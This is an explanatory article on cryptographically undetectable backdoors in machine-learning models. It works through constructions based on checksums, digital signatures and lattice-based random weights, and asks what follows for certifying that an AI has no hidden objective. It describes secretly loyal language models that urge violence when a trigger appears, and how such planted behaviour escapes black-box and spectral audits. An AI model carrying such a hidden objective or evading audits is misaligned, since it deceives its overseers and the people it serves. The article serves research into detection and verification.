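# Undetectable Backdoors and the Limits of Certifying That an AI Model Has No Hidden Objective

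## What a certificate of no hidden objective would have to show

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is behaviour that someone has deliberately planted and that appears only on inputs the planter can produce or foresee. Research on backdoors was long a contest between people inventing ways to plant them and people inventing ways to find them. Then *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave precise definitions and proved that, in some simple kinds of network, someone can plant a backdoor that no auditor with a realistic amount of computing power can detect, even with access to the entire model. The proof assumes that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe.

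The result matters beyond the security of any one product because governments are beginning to delegate intelligence analysis and military planning to AI, and some writers foresee AI systems with power over whole institutions. People who had to live under such a system would want a certificate, meaning evidence a checker can verify, that it has no hidden objective.

### What a trained model is

A neural network is a long calculation. The input, such as a photograph, a loan application or a sentence, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by other numbers, called weights, adds up the results, and applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing every negative value with zero. This repeats layer after layer until the network reaches an output. The network's architecture is the number of layers, their widths and how they connect.

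Training usually starts from random weights. The trainer runs the network on examples from the training data, measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it, then repeats this many times. *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026), lecture notes from an MIT course, presents this as a pipeline from data to training algorithm to finished model to use, and an adversary can interfere at every stage. They can replace some of the data, alter the training code, choose the supposedly random numbers or edit the finished weights. Changing only the order of the training data may make the model perform much worse.

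Someone who holds the weights can compute a model's exact output for any input, but there are far too many inputs to check them all. Even a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible versions, roughly a 1 followed by 236 zeros. The weights also have no labels explaining what they do. In an ordinary program, someone planting a backdoor might have to write a line that approves any loan to a certain person, which a reviewer could read. In a network, the same exception can be spread across millions of weights, none of which looks odd by itself.

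### Backdoors, hidden objectives and AIs that hold power

Goldwasser and colleagues illustrate a backdoor with a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan classifier. The classifier takes a customer's name, age, income, address and desired amount, and approves or refuses the loan. The firm delivers a model that does well on the bank's test data, but the firm keeps a secret backdoor key. With the key, the firm can tell any customer how to change an application very slightly, for instance in the last digits of the amount, so that the model approves it. The altered application is the trigger, the input that activates the backdoor. The firm could sell this as a service, and the bank's spot checks would miss the backdoor because such applications almost never turn up by chance.

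A hidden objective is a goal a model pursues that nobody has disclosed to its overseers. If the goal serves a particular person or organisation, it is a secret loyalty. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, built small examples by training Qwen-2.5, a freely available language model, on conversations they designed. The resulting models act as ordinary assistants until a user expresses extreme views that, if acted on, would benefit one particular politician. They then encourage the user to act, including violently. They did this in about 70% of test conversations that met the condition, at most once in 40 conversations that did not, and at most once in 100 with a different politician.

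Lamerton and Roger place such models on a spectrum, from those that give a fixed response to a fixed trigger to those that advance their principal's interests in whatever circumstances arise. *Secretly Loyal AIs*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses the term only for models at the flexible end and excludes a model that merely drops its restrictions when it reads a password. The distinction matters to an auditor because a flexible loyalty may have no single trigger phrase or image to search for.

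Hidden objectives can also arise without anyone planting them. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a deployed xAI system that showed undisclosed behaviour favouring a particular party. xAI called the behaviour unintended and traced it to the model's knowledge of its own provenance. So a certificate that nobody planted an objective would not show that the model has no hidden objective. The theory of backdoors is still relevant, because a test that cannot detect planted objectives cannot certify the absence of all hidden objectives.

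A permanent objective is a goal that an AI keeps and protects against any later attempt to change it. A controlling AI is one with enough power over institutions or force that its goals decide what happens. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* describes a scenario that involves both. People give a highly capable AI the power to enforce a constitution, which makes it a controlling AI. They store copies of its weights in several places and reload the original from time to time to check that the AIs doing the enforcing still hold its goals. This procedure makes the objective permanent, but it would also preserve any goal someone had planted in the original.

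### Who would ask for the certificate

Rival states have the most obvious reason to want such a certificate. *Treaty-Following AI*, a legal proposal, describes AI agents that carry out a state's instructions except where these would breach a designated treaty, and presents them as a commitment that other states could verify. That commitment is worth little if an agent contains an exception that only its owner can switch on. Arms control has faced a similar problem with missiles. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which had an identical first stage, so inspectors told them apart by their neutron signatures. Such methods cannot confirm what an AI model will do, as Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* observes.

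A public that hands power to an AI needs evidence beforehand that it has no hidden objective, because the public could not correct a mistake later if the AI were in control and its objective were permanent. The harm could be hard to notice. Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes a system that is "blind" to intelligence that would incriminate the actor it favours. The article also argues that the US executive branch has every incentive to catch a model that favours its developer or a foreign power.

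That incentive does not obviously extend to a model that favours the officials in charge. A successor government faces this problem because it inherits systems that were ordered and tested by a predecessor it has reason to distrust. It may hold all the weights and still depend on its predecessor's records for everything else.

### What a test must do

Suppose a certifying test takes a model and returns pass or fail. An honest model is one that the stated training procedure produced with nothing planted. The test is complete if honest models pass and sound if planted ones fail. A test could be complete just by passing every model, or sound just by failing every model, so a useful test has to be both, with small error rates. For example, it might pass 99 honest models in 100 and only one planted model in 100. Completeness tends to get less attention, but without it a state that had kept its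 word could not show that it had, and a treaty could collapse over a false alarm.

Most audits offer something weaker. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) sort audits of AI companies into four levels of assurance and write a sample conclusion for each. At the lowest level, the auditors spend a few weeks querying the system, mostly trust the company's statements and report that "we found no evidence" of a given capability. Such an audit cannot detect intentional concealment. At the second level, they repeat some of the company's own evaluations and assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. The third level involves years of continuous monitoring and full access to the models, but a very sceptical party would still decline to rely on it where the stakes were very high.

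Only the fourth level is meant for an adversary who cheats with large resources. Brundage and colleagues call it "treaty-grade" and connect it with possible agreements between the United States and China. It involves several independent audit teams, unannounced inspections and tamper-evident records, and they judged it infeasible in January 2026. Its sample conclusion is that a company has complied with limits on further training "even accounting for potential evasion attempts". That conclusion is about what the company did with its models, and none of the four sample conclusions concerns a model's goals.

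Finding no hidden objective doesn't show that there is none, partly because a trigger can be too rare to find by sampling. If a trigger occurs in one input out of a billion, an auditor who tries a million random inputs has a 99.9% chance of never meeting it, and whoever plants the trigger decides how rare it is. Proving absence also takes a different kind of evidence from proving existence. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows how the trainer of certain networks can produce a short proof of having trained them. A checker runs the model on two inputs and confirms that the outputs are abnormally close. The genuine proof always passes, and nobody else has a realistic chance of forging one, so the check is complete and sound. But it establishes that something exists, which takes only one example. "No hidden objective" is a claim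 about every input and every circumstance, so no list of examples can establish it. Proving it would take a mathematical argument about the whole network, or evidence from outside the network about where it came from.

### The vocabulary of undetectability

Cryptographers measure effort against a size parameter n, such as the length of a secret key. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps stays below some fixed power of n. At n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. A machine that performs a billion billion steps a second would take some 40,000 years to finish the second. A probability is negligible if, for every polynomial p, it falls below 1/p(n) once n is large enough. For example, 1/2ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰ is not. This definition suits security because an attacker who makes a polynomial number of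 attempts, each with a negligible chance of success, still has only a negligible chance overall.

A distinguisher is an algorithm that labels a model "planted" or "honest". Its advantage is the difference between its probability of labeling a planted model "planted" and its probability of labeling an honest one "planted". If it labels 53% of planted models and 50% of honest ones "planted", its advantage is 0.03. A backdoor is computationally undetectable if every polynomial-time distinguisher has only negligible advantage.

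The definition also depends on what the distinguisher receives. With black-box access, it can only submit inputs and see outputs. With white-box access, it has the full description of the model, including every weight, and in Choi and Wu's version, the training data as well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model, so a backdoor that is undetectable with white-box access is also undetectable with black-box access. The converse is false, because inspecting the weights may reveal a backdoor that no sequence of queries would expose. Goldwasser and colleagues also define a kind of access weaker than black-box, in which the distinguisher sees only averages such as overall accuracy. The bank's check on its test data was of this kind.

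Total variation distance measures how far apart two probability distributions are, regardless of the observer's computing power. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two distributions give to each outcome. For a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 53% of the time, the distance is ½(0.03 + 0.03) = 0.03. This is also the largest advantage that any distinguisher can have after seeing one toss. If the distance between the distributions of planted and honest models is small, the backdoor is statistically undetectable, and even an auditor with unlimited computing power can barely tell the two apart.

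The two kinds of undetectability can differ greatly. A pseudorandom generator stretches a short random string, the seed, into a longer one that looks random. A generator that turns 100 random bits into 200 can produce at most 2¹⁰⁰ of the 2²⁰⁰ possible strings, so the total variation distance between its output and true randomness is almost 1, the maximum. An observer with unlimited time could try every seed to see whether any produces the string in question. But if the generator is secure, no polynomial-time distinguisher has more than negligible advantage.

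Security of this kind depends on one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. The standard candidate is multiplying two large prime numbers, which is quick, but nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist. Almost every claim of computational undetectability depends on a hardness assumption, which is the premise that some particular problem has no fast solution.

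A proof by reduction shows that a successful fast auditor could be used to break the cryptographic assumption. Suppose that a trainer draws a network's starting values from a pseudorandom generator and keeps the seed, and that some fast auditor can tell the resulting models from honest ones with advantage 0.03. Anyone could then test a string of unknown origin by using it as the starting values, training the network, and giving the model to the auditor. The model is an honest one if the string was truly random, and one of the trainer's if it came from the generator. The auditor's answer therefore tells generator output from true randomness with advantage 0.03, and the whole test runs in polynomial time. If the generator is secure, this is impossible, so no such auditor exists. The trainer here has a secret but no backdoor, because the seed gives no control over the model's outputs. Planting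 a backdoor takes random-looking numbers that do give control, which Goldwasser and colleagues found.

A test's advantage limits how complete and sound it can be at the same time. If a test passes honest models with probability 0.99 and its advantage is at most 0.03, it must pass planted models with probability at least 0.96. If its advantage is negligible, it passes planted models almost as often as honest ones, so any gain in completeness brings an almost equal loss in soundness. This limit applies when the checker sees only the finished model or its answers, but not when the checker also supplied the random numbers or watched the training.

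## Hiding a trigger from tests of behaviour

The simplest way to check a model is to run it on many inputs and look for bad outputs. Suppose the model misbehaves on a fraction p of the inputs it will receive, and a tester draws n of those inputs at random. The chance that all n outputs are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−pn) and falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So a tester who sees n clean outputs can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. That bound is about 0.3% after 1,000 clean tests and about 3 in a million after a million.

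This bound is useful for ordinary faults. A bank that expects ten million applications can calculate that it should see at most about 30 failures, and may decide to accept that. The bound helps little against a planted trigger, which can be far rarer. If a trigger turns up once in 2¹²⁸ random draws, or about once in 3 × 10³⁸, a tester would need about 10³⁹ clean results to push the bound down to that level. A machine running a billion billion tests a second would need about 30 trillion years to get them. An auditor who suspects such a trigger should be almost exactly as suspicious after a million clean tests as before. The trigger's rarity doesn't protect the bank, because a customer who has bought a trigger submits it on purpose.

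Auditors can also choose their tests systematically instead of at random. For example, they can change an application one digit at a time, look for places where the decision flips, and use each result to choose the next test. A proof that testing fails has to cover every such strategy, including those nobody has thought of yet.

### What counts as a backdoor

In the loan example, the bank uses its test data to confirm that the classifier is accurate. It also wants to confirm that a slight change to an application never flips the decision. Goldwasser and colleagues ask whether a dishonest trainer can make that second check useless.

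Let Train be the honest training procedure, which takes sample data and returns a classifier h. A backdoor is a pair of algorithms. The first, called Backdoor, is itself a training procedure. It takes the same data and a security parameter n, and returns a classifier h′ together with a backdoor key. The second, called Activate, takes any input x and the key, and returns an altered input x′ that satisfies two conditions:

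- x′ lies within a fixed distance γ of x;
- h′(x′) = −h′(x), where +1 and −1 stand for the two possible decisions.

A second version of the definition covers models that output a score between −1 and 1. The key holder picks −1 or 1, and Activate finds a nearby input whose score is close to that value.

The dishonest firm runs Backdoor once, before delivery, and runs Activate each time a customer pays. The bank receives only h′.

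Undetectability is a separate requirement, which here means that tests cannot tell the models Backdoor returns from those Train returns. An oddity in h′ is therefore evidence of a backdoor only if honest models lack it. The backdoored model must also be about as accurate as an honest one, since otherwise an accuracy test would separate them. For the same reason, triggers must be vanishingly rare among natural inputs.

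### A checksum that already defeats testing

Goldwasser and colleagues start with a simple construction that uses no cryptography. It converts each number in the input to a bit, which is 1 if the number is zero or more and 0 if it is negative. The attacker divides the bits into n groups and secretly chooses "odd" or "even" for each group. An input passes the check if the number of 1s in every group is odd or even as chosen.

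For example, take twelve bits in three groups of four, and suppose the secret requires the number of 1s in the groups to be odd, even and odd, in that order. The input 1011 0110 1001 has three 1s in its first group, two in its second and two in its third, so it fails only on the third group. Flipping any one bit in that group makes the input pass. A random input passes with probability 1/8, and no input needs more than three flips to pass. With n groups, the probability is 1/2ⁿ and the number of flips needed is at most n, which may be a tiny part of an input with millions of numbers.

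The planter adds this check to an honest network. If an input fails the check, the network's output is unchanged. If the input passes, the output is the sign of one chosen number in the input, which the key holder sets to get the output they want. In total, the key holder changes at most n + 1 of the input's numbers.

This defeats any auditor who can only ask the network questions. Until a question triggers the backdoor, every answer is the one the honest network would have given, so the auditor learns nothing about the secret. Each question has a 1/2ⁿ chance of triggering it, and q questions together have a chance of at most q/2ⁿ. The argument needs no hardness assumption and holds even if the auditor has unlimited computing power, provided the number of questions is far below 2ⁿ.

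Anyone who reads the altered network can find the secret and make triggers. Someone who collects enough triggers can do the same, because each odd-or-even condition is a linear equation in the input's bits, and ordinary algebra recovers the equations from examples. The firm's customers could therefore soon make their own triggers.

### Digital signatures

A digital signature solves both problems. A signature scheme consists of three algorithms. The first generates a secret signing key and a public verification key. The second uses the signing key to compute a signature for a message. The third uses the verification key to check whether a signature is valid for a given message. The US government's *Stateless Hash-Based Digital Signature Standard* (NIST, 2024) lists the usual purposes as detecting unauthorised changes to data and authenticating the signer. For example, a phone can store its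 maker's verification key and refuse any software update that lacks a valid signature. Unlike a handwritten signature, a digital one depends on the message, so a signature copied onto a different document won't be valid.

The security requirement is defined as a game. A forger receives the verification key and may request signatures on as many messages of her choice as she has time for. She wins if she then produces a valid message-signature pair that she did not receive in that exchange. The scheme is strongly unforgeable if every polynomial-time forger wins with only negligible probability. In 1988 Shafi Goldwasser, the first author of the backdoor paper, worked with two colleagues to devise the first signature scheme with a rigorous proof of security, according to Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors*.

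### A signature check beside the classifier

The construction splits every input into three parts: w, which is most of the input; y, a single bit; and σ, a stretch as long as a signature. The planted classifier works as follows:

- if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), then h′(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y;
- otherwise, h′(w, y, σ) = h(w, y, σ).

The backdoor key is the signing key, and the classifier contains only the verification key. To turn an application into a trigger, the firm keeps w unchanged, sets y to 0 for "approve" or 1 for "refuse", signs (w, y), and replaces σ with the signature. If signatures are n bits long, at most n + 1 positions change.

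Anyone who handles a model between training and delivery could add this kind of backdoor, because the check for the trigger sits alongside the finished classifier. They don't need the training data or any role in training.

The input must be large enough to hide a signature. Practical signatures run to hundreds of bits or more, and the last two digits of a loan amount hold fewer than seven, so a real loan application would have to include something larger, such as a scanned document. A 512-bit signature would take up most of a black-and-white image of 28 by 28 pixels. A colour photograph of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels contains three million numbers, and the same signature with its extra bit would change at most 513 of them, each by an amount too small to see. Later researchers have extended the construction to image classification, as *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) notes in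 its survey of the field.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if strongly unforgeable signature schemes exist, then for every training procedure there is a backdoor that is black-box undetectable and non-replicable. Non-replicable means, roughly, that seeing triggers does not help anyone make new ones.

### Why finding a difference means forging a signature

The proof of undetectability is a reduction, like the earlier one with the pseudorandom generator. Suppose a fast auditor that can only ask the models questions distinguishes h′ from h with advantage 0.03. The two models' answers can differ only when a question contains a valid signature, so the auditor must ask such a question with probability at least 0.03.

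A forger who has only the verification key can train h herself and add the signature check, which needs no other key. She then runs the auditor on the resulting model and checks each of its questions for a valid signature. At least 3% of the time she finds one, and so has forged a signature in polynomial time without the signing key. If the signature scheme is secure, such a forgery can succeed only with negligible probability, so no such auditor exists.

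The argument still holds if the forger gives the auditor the complete description of h′, which she already has. So even someone who reads every weight cannot find an input on which h′ and h disagree. This is the signature's advantage over the checksum, because anyone who reads the weights can extract the checksum's secret.

For the same reason, h′ has nearly the same accuracy as the original model. If the two models disagreed on one ordinary application in a thousand, someone could forge signatures by drawing ordinary applications at random.

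The result also answers the bank's question about slight changes. An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that it fools a model, and many classifiers have them without anyone planting them. Suppose someone invents a training method whose classifiers have none. A dishonest trainer could use that method and add the signature check. Every input with enough room for a signature would then have an adversarial example close by, but no efficient test of behaviour could distinguish this classifier from a perfectly robust one. The theorem covers every training procedure, so a better training method would not prevent this.

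The guarantee is asymptotic, so it describes what happens as signatures grow longer but does not give a safe length for any particular scheme. To choose a length, someone planting a backdoor has to rely on what cryptographers know about attacks on the scheme, as anyone else who uses signatures does.

### What the theorem assumes

Strongly unforgeable signatures exist if one-way functions do, and a simple scheme shows the connection. Before signing a single "yes" or "no", a signer picks two long random strings, one for each answer, applies a one-way function to both, and publishes the results as her verification key. To sign "yes", she reveals the first string, and anyone can apply the function and compare the result with the published one. To forge a "no", someone would have to find a string that produces the second published result, which means reversing the function. For a longer message,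 the signer uses one pair of strings for each bit.

Such a key can safely sign only one message, because every signature reveals part of the secret. Building a key that signs any number of messages takes much more work. Naor and Yung showed that a certain kind of hash function, which condenses a long message into a short digest, is enough. Rompel, in *One-Way Functions are Necessary and Sufficient for Secure Signatures*, then built such hash functions from an arbitrary one-way function. Katz and Koo (2005), in *On Constructing Universal One-Way Hash Functions from Arbitrary One-Way Functions*, pointed out that nobody had yet published a complete proof of this last step. Secure signatures also require one-way functions, because if every easily computed function were easy to reverse, a forger could work back from the verification key to a signing key.

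The assumption is much weaker than the security of any particular scheme, and events in late 2026 show why that matters. An AI model at Anthropic discovered a quantum algorithm for the structured lattice problems behind some recent encryption standards. Aaronson (2026) explains in *Now It Can Be Told* that the algorithm is still impractical, even for someone with a large quantum computer, and that problems on general lattices apparently remain hard. NIST, the US standards agency, said in December 2026 that it remained confident in its standards. That same week, Britain's cybersecurity agency confirmed a separate, undisclosed discovery that affects algorithms "currently in use" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*).

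If the planter's signature scheme is broken, anyone who can read the verification key in a model already delivered may be able to make triggers for it. The planter can use a different scheme in new models, such as the hash-based one standardized in 2024.

A proof that P = NP could rule out every one-way function. P = NP means that whenever a computer can quickly check a solution, it can also quickly find one. No one has proved or disproved this, and most computer scientists expect it to be false. Basu and Sabin (2026), in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets*, quote the cryptographer Nicky Mouha, who says that such a proof would make almost all cryptography breakable in theory, though not necessarily in practice.

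Behavioural testing would be unreliable even if cryptography collapsed. Hiding a checksum trigger from auditors who can only query the model does not require a one-way function, so the planter could go back to the checksum. The planter would lose only the extra protection that signatures give against people who read the model or collect triggers.

### Why captured triggers do not help

A customer of the dishonest firm might take a genuine trigger to the bank, or an investigator might pose as a customer and buy a thousand. If the backdoor uses a checksum, either could be enough to reconstruct the key. Non-replicability rules this out.

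Goldwasser and colleagues define a non-replicable backdoor by comparing two kinds of attacker. The first receives the model and can request triggers for any inputs she likes, while the second receives only the model. The backdoor is non-replicable if, for every efficient attacker of the first kind, there is one of the second kind who does almost as well at producing a new pair of similar inputs that get different decisions. A pair doesn't count as new if it contains a trigger the first attacker received, since she could otherwise match that trigger with another nearby input. Requiring that nobody without the key can produce any such pair would be too strict, because the original classifier may have adversarial examples of its own, which anyone might find.

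The proof shows how the second attacker can imitate the first. She generates her own pair of keys, makes a copy of the model with her verification key in place of the original, and runs the first attacker on that copy. Because she holds the matching signing key, she can supply any triggers the first attacker requests. The first attacker then produces a new pair, consisting of an input and an altered version of it. The altered input cannot contain a valid signature, since that would be a forgery. It must therefore exploit some weakness of the original classifier h, so the same pair works on the real model too. The second attacker can thus find such a pair without seeing any of the real model's triggers.

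This is also why the theorem requires *strong* unforgeability. An ordinary scheme might let someone turn a valid signature into a different valid signature on the same message. A customer could then convert an old trigger into a new one without the key.

In the loan example, each signature covers one customer's details and one decision. If a neighbour copies the altered digits into her own application, the signature does not match and the classifier treats the application normally. Resubmitting the identical application would still work. An investigator who holds one trigger can show the bank a strange decision but cannot make a second trigger to demonstrate a pattern, so the firm can say the first was an ordinary adversarial example.

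If a government built a secret exception into its own military AI, non-replicability would prevent an adversary who intercepted a signed command from writing a different command that the system would accept, though the adversary could still replay the original. The proof does not depend on the output being a yes or a no, so the same reasoning covers any model whose inputs have room for a signature.

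### What a reader of the model can see

The theorem covers only auditors with black-box access. Goldwasser and colleagues do not try to hide the signature check, and acknowledge that someone who examines the model may be able to tell that it has a backdoor. Michael Kim, a co-author, told Quanta Magazine that the check might be Python code attached to the network that amounts to "If the evil mechanism is triggered, then do something different."

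The planter can also build the check out of artificial neurons, so that the whole model is a single network. With signatures based on lattice problems, this takes only four layers, so it adds no depth to a network that already has four or more. "Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" suggests that such a network would look more natural than one with a visible attachment, but does not prove that it is undetectable. Honest training on loan data would not be expected to produce a signature verifier, so an auditor who recognises one has found the backdoor, even though she cannot trigger it. The planter might still disguise the check by obfuscation, rewriting the program so that nobody can understand how it works.

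Many auditors have no access to a model's weights, including those who work at the lowest level of assurance that Brundage and colleagues describe. A company that rents a model over the internet also lacks access, as does an inspector whose host government refuses to release the weights of a military system. An auditor who has the weights but only runs tests on the model gains nothing from having them. The theorem applies in full in all these cases, and asking more or cleverer questions will not help.

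An auditor who studies the weights can detect the plain signature backdoor, but not a second backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues, in which the trainer tampers only with the random numbers used in training. This second backdoor is replicable, because a person who sees one input before and after its alteration can work out the key. In 2022 Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether anyone could plant, in a model from a natural training procedure, a backdoor that is both undetectable from the weights and non-replicable.

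## Hiding a trigger in the random numbers used for training

Unlike the signature check, the second backdoor by Goldwasser and colleagues adds nothing to the network's architecture. The trainer runs the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm draws. The network's weights look like ordinary random numbers, but adding one secret list of numbers to an input reverses the decision.

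### Networks with a random first layer

The construction needs a training method that draws random numbers and then leaves them unchanged. Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht introduced such a method, Random Fourier Features, in 2007. The network has a single hidden layer of m artificial neurons. For each neuron, the trainer draws a list of weights gᵢ, one for every number in the input, from the standard normal distribution, the bell curve centred on zero with variance 1. The trainer also draws an offset bᵢ between 0 and 1. The neuron multiplies each input number by its weight, adds up the products and the offset, and takes a cosine to produce a feature of the input.

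Only the last step involves learning. The trainer fits one output weight wᵢ to each feature, using any standard method for separating two classes. The finished classifier is

h(x) = sgn( Σᵢ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

Here ⟨gᵢ, x⟩ is the sum of products and sgn gives the sign, +1 or −1. The quantity inside the inner brackets is an angle measured in turns. Adding a whole turn leaves the cosine unchanged, and adding half a turn reverses its sign.

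Random features work as the basis for a classifier. Rahimi and Recht showed that, with enough neurons, a network built on them performs about as well as a Gaussian kernel method, which classifies a new input by its distance from the training examples. The number of neurons required grows only slightly faster than the number of input values.

### What the theorem guarantees

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that a dishonest trainer can replace the Gaussian random numbers used in training with numbers from a different distribution, built around a secret backdoor key. Adding the key to an input then flips the network's decision. If certain lattice problems are hard even for quantum computers, no polynomial-time method gives an auditor more than a negligible advantage in telling the backdoored network from an honest one, even if she has every weight and all the training data.

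The trainer can also make the trigger small. For an input of d numbers and any constant c, the trainer can choose a key that changes at most d^(1/c) of them and has length 2d^(1/2c). With a million numbers and c = 3, the key changes at most 100 numbers and has length 20. The drawback is that the secret then occupies only 100 positions, and the problem that protects it has only about 100 dimensions. Like the signature theorem, this result is asymptotic and does not give a safe size.

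The result holds for any data and any way of fitting the output weights, including methods designed to resist adversarial examples. It requires only that the weighted sum not lie too close to zero, where tiny errors could change its sign.

The trainer can even show the bank the random draws, since they are the first-layer weights and offsets. The bank might also demand a cryptographic proof that the trainer ran the right algorithm on the right data. A dishonest trainer could supply a valid one unless the bank also controlled the source of the random numbers.

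### Weights that lie in layers

The altered draws come from a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, or CLWE, which Bruna, Regev, Song and Tang studied in 2021. Fix a secret direction s, a list of d numbers with total length 1. A solver receives many pairs (y, z), where y is a list of d independent normal draws. In one version of the problem, z is a random number between 0 and 1 that has nothing to do with y. In the other version,

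z = γ⟨y, s⟩ + e (mod 1)

where γ is a fixed number of at least 2√d, e is a small random error, and "mod 1" means keeping only the fractional part. The solver must work out which version the pairs come from.

Without the error and the "mod 1", each pair would be a linear equation in the d unknown numbers of s, and d pairs would be enough to solve for them with school algebra. The error makes each result approximate, and "mod 1" discards its whole-number part. For d = 100, γ is at least 20, and at γ = 20 the discarded part averages about 16 in size and can be positive or negative.

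The backdoor uses a variant of the original problem that keeps only the pairs in which z is close to 1/2, then discards z. For each remaining list y, γ⟨y, s⟩ is close to a whole number plus a half. As points in space, these lists lie in thin parallel layers, so researchers call the distribution "Gaussian pancakes". Distinguishing these points from ordinary normal draws is as hard as that problem.

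The dishonest trainer uses such lists as the first-layer weights and keeps γs as the backdoor key. To make the key sparse, the trainer puts the layered numbers in a few randomly chosen input positions and fills the rest with ordinary normal draws.

The proof of undetectability uses the same kind of reduction as the one for the pseudorandom generator. The rest of training is efficient and treats both kinds of weights alike, so an auditor who could recognise planted networks could also recognise layered points and thereby solve CLWE.

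### How the key flips the answer

For example, suppose the input is x = (1, 2) and the key is (1, 1). The network has three features with output weights 2, −1 and 1, and the trainer has chosen the first-layer weights from the layers belonging to this key.

| Feature | Weights g | Offset b | Turns for x | Cosine for x | Turns the key adds | Cosine for x + key |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.3, 0.2) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.5 | −0.81 |
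| 2 | (−1.1, −0.4) | 0.1 | −1.8 | 0.31 | −1.5 | −0.31 |
| 3 | (0.8, 0.7) | 0.4 | 2.6 | −0.81 | 1.5 | 0.81 |

For the original input, the weighted sum is 2 × 0.81 − 0.31 − 0.81 = 0.50, which is positive, so the network approves. For the altered input (2, 3), every cosine flips sign, so the sum is −0.50 and the network refuses.

The key shifts each angle by half a turn plus a whole number of turns that varies between features. Whole turns have no effect on a cosine, so each feature changes sign. This happens whatever the starting angle, so the same key works on every input. It also works for any output weights, so the trainer can do the rest of the training honestly.

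Real planted weights meet the condition only approximately. If the key added 0.51, −1.49 and 1.52 turns, the sum would be −0.71 and the decision would still flip. In an honest network, the key would add unrelated fractions of a turn. The chance that three features all come within 0.02 of a half turn is 0.04³, or about 1 in 16,000. With hundreds of features, the chance that they all do is negligible.

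### What an auditor sees in the weights

Many backdoor detectors are spectral, meaning they measure how much a collection of vectors varies in each direction and flag any direction that stands out. Goldwasser and colleagues expect such methods to catch many backdoors planted by poisoning the training data. The methods fail against the layered weights, which vary by almost exactly the normal amount in every direction, including the secret one, because the layers are stacked under the same bell curve that honestly generated weights follow. If the layers were one unit apart, the variance along the secret direction would differ from 1 by about two parts in ten million. The theorem requires them to be at most half a unit apart, which reduces the difference to about two parts in 10³² or less.

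An auditor who knew the secret direction could see the layers by plotting a histogram of the weights along it. But for d = 100, the layers are at most 1/20 of a unit apart, and a histogram along a direction more than a few degrees off shows only a smooth bell curve. Fewer than one direction in 10¹²⁰ is within three degrees of the right one. An auditor with unlimited computing power could still find the right direction by trying them all, so this backdoor is computationally undetectable but not statistically undetectable.

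The reduction also covers any cleverer searches that might exist. A spectral detector that worked would solve CLWE and so yield a fast quantum method for lattice problems that have no known fast solution after decades of effort. Goldwasser and colleagues also cite independent evidence from earlier proofs that methods relying only on averages over the data need more than polynomial effort on closely related problems, even though a modest number of samples contains enough information to solve them.

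### A trigger that anyone can copy

A customer of the dishonest firm can recover the backdoor key by subtracting her original application from the altered one. She can then add the key to a neighbour's application or sell it, so the firm loses its monopoly on the backdoor after one sale. The signature backdoor would have prevented this.

Copying also gives investigators a test that they would not have with the signature backdoor. Someone with one trigger and the network's weights can multiply the key by each neuron's weights and check whether the result is always close to a whole number plus a half. In a 1,000-neuron network without the backdoor, the chance that every result falls within 0.01 of such a value is 0.02¹⁰⁰⁰. One captured trigger would therefore let the bank prove to a court that the network has a backdoor, which would otherwise be undetectable. The planter takes this risk each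 time she uses the key, so she may prefer to save it for a single occasion.

### A version for ReLU networks

Cosines are unusual in modern networks, but Goldwasser and colleagues sketch a similar backdoor for a network with one hidden layer of the more common ReLU neurons, which replace negative values with zero. The trainer again draws the first-layer weights at random. The network averages its neurons' outputs and approves if the average exceeds a threshold.

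This time the trainer hides extra variance in one secret direction that involves only a few input positions. Honest weights have variance 1 in every direction, while planted weights have variance 1 + θ in the secret one. Finding such a direction is the problem of sparse principal component analysis (sparse PCA), which looks, among directions that use few coordinates, for the one in which data varies most.

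Ordinary spectral methods miss the extra variation because chance alone produces larger variation. If there are as many neurons as input numbers, the measured variance of honest weights reaches about 4 in some directions, so a true variance of 1.5 does not stand out. Checking the sparse directions one at a time is also infeasible, because there are about 3 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 positions out of 1,000.

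To use the backdoor, the key holder adds a multiple of the secret direction to the input. This makes the neurons' outputs vary more, and because negative values become zero, more variation means a higher average. Suppose the network approves an input when the average exceeds 0.5, and the variance in the secret direction is 1.5. An input of length 1 gives an average of about 0.40. Adding a step of length 0.7 in the secret direction, at right angles to the input, raises the average to 0.53, so the network approves. The same step in an ordinary direction raises it only to 0.49. The key can only raise the average, so its holder can obtain approvals but not refusals.

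### Whether the key gives its holder any power

Bogdanov and colleagues define the strength of a backdoor as the ratio between what the key holder can achieve and the best that an efficient outsider can achieve without the key. The key gives its holder real power only if this ratio is above one. They report that it is below one for the cosine construction, and credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with pointing out that an outsider can efficiently outperform the planter. Goldwasser and colleagues had not analysed what outsiders could do.

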